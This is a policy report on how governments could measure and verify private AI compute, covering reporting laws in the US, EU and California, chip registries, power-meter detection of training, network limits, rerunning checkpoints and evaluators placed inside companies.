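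Results from individual models support the view that a larger training run doesn't guarantee a better model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4.5 scored 137, because o3 had gone through much more reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5.

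机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if nothing limits the pace of its research. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all need it. On that view, forecasters should pay less attention to the largest training run and more to total research compute. Outsiders can't yet track that total well, even for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

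## What reporting laws and verification methods can reveal

Governments can order companies to report what chips they own and how they use them, and can send inspectors or install meters to check the reports. So far they have made little use of either power. Most laws in force concern AI models and barely cover the chips that run them.

### The missing third party

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies act as a checkpoint between AI developers and regulators. A cloud company has to know its customers to bill them, and it knows how many chips each one rents and for how long, so it could verify identities, keep records and report unusually large jobs. The paper also examines workload classification (telling training from inference) and compute accounting (adding up the computation a customer has used).

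A cloud company can do a simple version of this accounting without looking at the customer's data. If a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, the company can tell from its own invoices that the customer performed at most about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is the total at peak speed. At 40% of peak, the total would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company that trains on its own cluster has no supplier who could file such a report. Google DeepMind and the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX mostly train this way. Together they had about half of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, and a rule that applied only to cloud companies would not cover it. Such a rule would also treat competitors unequally, because regulators would learn about OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest jobs but not Google's.

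In a private rental, the chips' owner is a third party that can report on the tenant, but only in part. SpaceX knows that Anthropic is its tenant, how many GPUs it supplies and how much electricity they draw. It may not know what the GPUs are computing, because a tenant can control the software on rented servers and has good reason to hide its work from a competitor. A reporting rule would also put SpaceX in the odd position of reporting on a rival that provides a large part of its revenue. If the tenant sublets some of the chips, the owner could unknowingly name the wrong user.

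Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight international proposals. Only two include customer checks by compute providers, while seven include on-site inspections of data centres.

### American rules on clusters and cloud customers

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 would have given the US government a list of large clusters. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This rule applied to chips in a single data centre connected by a fast network. Developers also had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

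The order didn't specify a number format for the cluster threshold, which corresponds to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or about 51,000 in 8-bit. Colossus 1 would have been above the threshold either way, and XTX's 25,000 GPUs below it. A company could also have stayed below the threshold by spreading its chips over several data centres.

When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the Commerce Department had proposed two related rules but finished neither. One would have required quarterly reports on large clusters and training runs. The other would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models. This second rule would have revealed only some foreign users of rented chips.

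### European duties on training compute and energy

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much computation and energy the training took, and to give regulators the figures on request. Developers must also notify the European Commission when a model's training computation passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let them estimate the computation from the model's size and training data, or by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, average utilisation and the training time.

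A company that chooses the second method has to record its own utilisation, which makes this one of the few rules that address the subject. But the figure covers only the training of one model, so it leaves out most experiments and all of the chips that serve users.

EU energy rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report each year who owns the site, where it is, how much power it can use and how much electricity it used. That is enough power for only about 340 H100s, so the threshold is far lower than the one in the American order. Regulators can calculate a site's average load from these figures. But the rules don't distinguish AI chips from other hardware, and the EU publishes the figures only as totals for many sites.

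### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. All of them must report serious incidents. The largest must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In California and New York, revenue matters only in deciding which developers have the extra duties of large developers, so a start-up with no income can still be covered (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

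Training a model triggers these duties, so a trading firm with a very large cluster but no frontier model has none. Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer's model has crossed the threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it.

SB 53 also doesn't require owners to report their chips. A California chip that nobody outside the company can locate is therefore unlocated but not undeclared, because its owner had no duty to declare it.

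### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

- The FRONTIER Act would have the larger developers register with the new regulator, according to a summary of the July version from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the same version, estimates that about five companies would also need continuing assessment by an independent organisation. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may have changed.
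- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It too would rely on independent organisations for testing. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the government require companies to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models".

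Compute is presumably one of those inputs. A regulator could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing how many chips a developer has and how they are being used, so the SAFE AI Act might reveal more about compute than the other two. However, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and its sponsors were still asking for advice on the text when they published their outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

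### California's proposal to publish compute allocations

A Californian bill, SB 27, goes much further on how compute is used. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. It would make the largest developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, R&D and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. It would also cap the share that goes to R&D.

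Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they think its measure of computing power is easy to game. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. For example, a developer might have only H100s, with half doing R&D at a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 20% and half serving customers at 10%, both relative to the 16-bit peak.

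| Way of counting | R&D share |
|---|---|
| Operations the chips performed | 67% |
| Peak capacity, 16-bit for all chips | 50% |
| Peak capacity, 16-bit for R&D and 8-bit for serving customers | 33% |

The same fleet could comply with a 40% cap or far exceed it, depending on the method used. It is unclear whether the bill would allow all three methods, though later versions may settle this. Until then, the monthly figures would be more useful for following one developer over time than for comparing two developers.

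The cap would start in April 2027, but Lifland and colleagues point out that developers wouldn't need outside verification of their reports until October 2028, and the regulator couldn't audit them before then.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Existence, owner and site | User | Use | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and its reporting rule | Revoked; rule unfinished when the order ended | Large clusters | Developers of the largest models | Largest training runs | No |
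| US customer-identification rule | Unfinished when the order ended | No | Foreign cloud customers | Their large training runs | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | No | Developer | Training of each model | Sometimes, for training |
| EU energy rules | In force | Data centres from 500 kilowatts, not their chips | No | No | Average electrical load |
| SB 53 | In force | No | Developer | Risks of internal use | No |
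| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Bills | No | Developer | Partly, through independent assessors | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No | Developer | Partly, through government evaluators | Possibly |
| SB 27 | Bill | No | Developer | Split between three purposes | No |

The entries for the federal proposals are based on published summaries, and the final texts could add or remove duties. Only SB 27 would make figures on a named company's use of compute public. Under the American order and the EU's rules, governments receive such details.

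### Completeness and correctness

A regulator who receives a report still has to check whether it is true. Parshall separates completeness, which means that every chip that could train a model is accounted for, from correctness, which means that the declared chips do what their owner has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in much the same way for rules that apply to thousands of chips running for months.

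Measuring private AI compute requires both a complete list of chips and a way to check what they are used for. An inspector could confirm every job at a declared site without learning of a second site that the owner left out. Even a perfect list of the world's chips would not show whether one of them was training a model or recommending videos.

### Registries and inspections

The most direct way to test completeness would be a registry that records each chip when it leaves the factory and tracks it to a data centre. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

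Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Owners would have to declare them when the registry began, and inspectors would have to search for any they left out. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this search is the first part of an agreement to fail as violations require less compute, because satellites miss small sites and inspectors have more ordinary buildings to check. Parshall's work on electricity meters makes that somewhat less certain, at least within one country. Distributed training makes the search harder because it lets developers train one model across many small clusters.

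The definition of a small cluster therefore matters. The draft treaty that Parshall examines limits speed and also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes. In distributed training, each cluster has to hold a complete copy of the model, and 640 billion 16-bit parameters alone would fill that much memory.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspections could begin immediately if countries agreed to them. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This requires only simple technology, but getting access is politically difficult.

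Inspectors might be able to check the general location of future chips without entering the buildings that house them. A server at a known place would send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometres away. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from anywhere, and Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering.

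### Telling training from inference by power draw

A meter on the cable into a data centre can give some idea of what the chips are doing. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Chips that serve users (inference) handle requests that arrive at random, so their power draw has no steady rhythm. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) similarly reports that training stays close to full power for days or months, with sudden drops that the operator can anticipate, while inference varies at random.

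*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect the rhythm of AI training in a datacentre's power use without trusting the operator. The rhythm drifts because one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. A search for a single fixed frequency therefore loses it, so the paper's method tracks the frequency as it changes. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, and wrongly flagged 1% of inference workloads as training.

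Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and each site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings from a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If monitors tested each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's map daily at that rate, they would investigate a false alarm about once every ten days.

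Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways for an operator to hide training. Only varying the amount of work in each step by an extreme amount defeated the method. At its most effective, this tactic hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. Irregular steps also make the model learn less efficiently. In small-scale training, the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result.

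All the power data were simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference workload themselves, so these percentages may not hold at a real site. They also let one main job draw 90% of the power for AI work, so the tests don't show whether a meter could detect a small training run beside a large service for users. Other work with a regular cycle would also set off the alarm.

Measuring closer to the chip gives a clearer signal. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a probe on a GPU's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In another study, readings from the chips' own counters identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when operators disguised the hardest workloads. A verifier who uses those counters also has to trust hardware that the operator controls.

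Power meters are promising because owners could add them to existing sites, but nobody has shown that they work in a real data centre with an uncooperative owner. Even a perfect result would only separate training from inference, and would not identify the model or show how much of the work the developer kept.

### Network measurements

Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange so that a verifier could compare it with the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing clusters, but Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis of the copied data as unfinished research.

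A simpler option is to limit a cluster's connections so that it can't take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users, which are short texts, but not the updates that chips exchange during training. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing technology. But it would suit only sites that had agreed to do nothing except inference, and owners could no longer move chips to research at night.

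### Rerunning declared work

A verifier can get much stronger evidence by repeating part of the training. The verifier randomly picks some of the intervals between the developer's saved checkpoints, reruns them on a separate cluster and compares the results. If a run has 10,000 intervals of equal length and the developer has faked 5% of them, rerunning 59 gives a 95% chance of including at least one fake and uses 0.6% of the original computation.

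The separate cluster is a serious obstacle because the developer must be sure it won't leak the model, and the verifier must be sure the developer can't tamper with it. Rival countries would probably have to build clusters specifically for this purpose. A dishonest developer might also design fake data or code that passes the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem.

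Rerunning also shows only that the declared work took place, not that nothing else did. To rule out other work, a verifier has to show that the declared work used up the available time:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − chip-hours needed for the verified work

The last term depends on utilisation. For example, the owner of a cluster of 100,000 H100s might declare a 90-day training run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at an MFU of 21%, and the verifier might confirm every step. If the owner's software could reach 40%, the declared run would have needed only 47 days, leaving 43 days for a secret run of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

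An MFU of 21% wouldn't be suspicious in itself, since Beam's was the same. According to Baker and colleagues, estimating the best possible MFU for a given workload and cluster is an unsolved problem. Until researchers solve it, an honest but inefficient owner may be hard to distinguish from one that is hiding something.

### What could be ready soon

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies.

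Methods that rely on people are closest to ready because they need no new hardware. How well they would work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A frontier training run involves many people, so somebody might well report a violation, whereas a trading firm's cluster may have only a handful of administrators.

Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that operators could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of development, but that engineers could design and test one type of secure processor, which operators could attach to existing chips, in under two years. Both groups also think that more physical access can make up for some of the missing technology, or that staff can provide evidence in the meantime.

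### Objections to reporting and inspections

Companies have good reason to keep details of their computing secret. Someone who knew how many chips a rival had, how heavily it used them and what share went to R&D could estimate the rival's costs and perhaps guess when its next model was due. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could slow innovation and give too much information and power to whoever runs it. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing, using technology that checks data without revealing it, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

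A simpler safeguard is for companies to send detailed reports to a regulator that publishes only totals, as the EU does for energy. This seems sufficient for most government purposes. It would do little for forecasters and investors, who would still have to estimate each company's compute.

A registry of data centres could help spies or saboteurs choose targets. It would add little about the largest sites, whose locations and cooling equipment are already on public maps. The sensitive details are those that don't appear in satellite images, such as which building holds a leading model. A registry would reveal much more about small sites, and would itself be worth stealing. Inspecting electricity data also raises privacy questions, though Parshall notes that American courts protect businesses less strictly than homes in this respect.

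The cost depends mostly on how much a government wants to verify. A basic report should be cheap, because schedulers already record which jobs use which chips. Trusted clusters, new sensors and replacement chips would be expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as a lower threshold brings more owners under the rules, which is a good reason to start with the largest owners.

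Compute is also a weak guide to risk, and this objection is harder to answer. Developers keep learning to get more capability from less compute. Lifland and colleagues think that a new model trained with under 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat the older, larger models that developers could still use for research under SB 27. Kaplan also thinks that staying at the frontier may not require runs above 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations doesn't prove that it is safe.

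But regulators can use compute figures to decide whom to examine without treating them as a measure of danger. A developer can more easily keep each training run below a threshold than run its experiments without chips. The objection is therefore strong against laws that depend on the size of a single run, but much weaker against reports on a developer's total compute and how the developer allocates it among different uses.

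### Evaluators inside companies

With the right access, an evaluator who works inside a company can read the scheduler's records and ask engineers what a job is for. This is probably the quickest way to learn about internal use, which satellites, sales records and power meters can't show. During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR got figures for training compute that no other outsider had.

Several American politicians want to make such access compulsory. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them at every company. The SAFE AI Act would use government employees for this role. In California, another bill introduced on 7 December, AB 1, would add embedded evaluators to SB 53 and lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according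 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

How much the public learns will depend on the terms of access. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that an evaluator may be unable to publish the most useful evidence. Evaluators also focus on dangerous models and may have no instructions to record how many chips are idle. Once they had access to the logs, they could report figures such as total chip-hours, the share used for R&D and the average MFU with little extra work.

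Evaluators can't easily check whether they have seen all of a company's clusters, because they depend on the company to show them. They also see only one company's work. An evaluator at Anthropic could find out what runs on the GPUs that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1, but not what SpaceX does with the chips it keeps for itself. XTX and other owners that don't build frontier models would have no evaluators.
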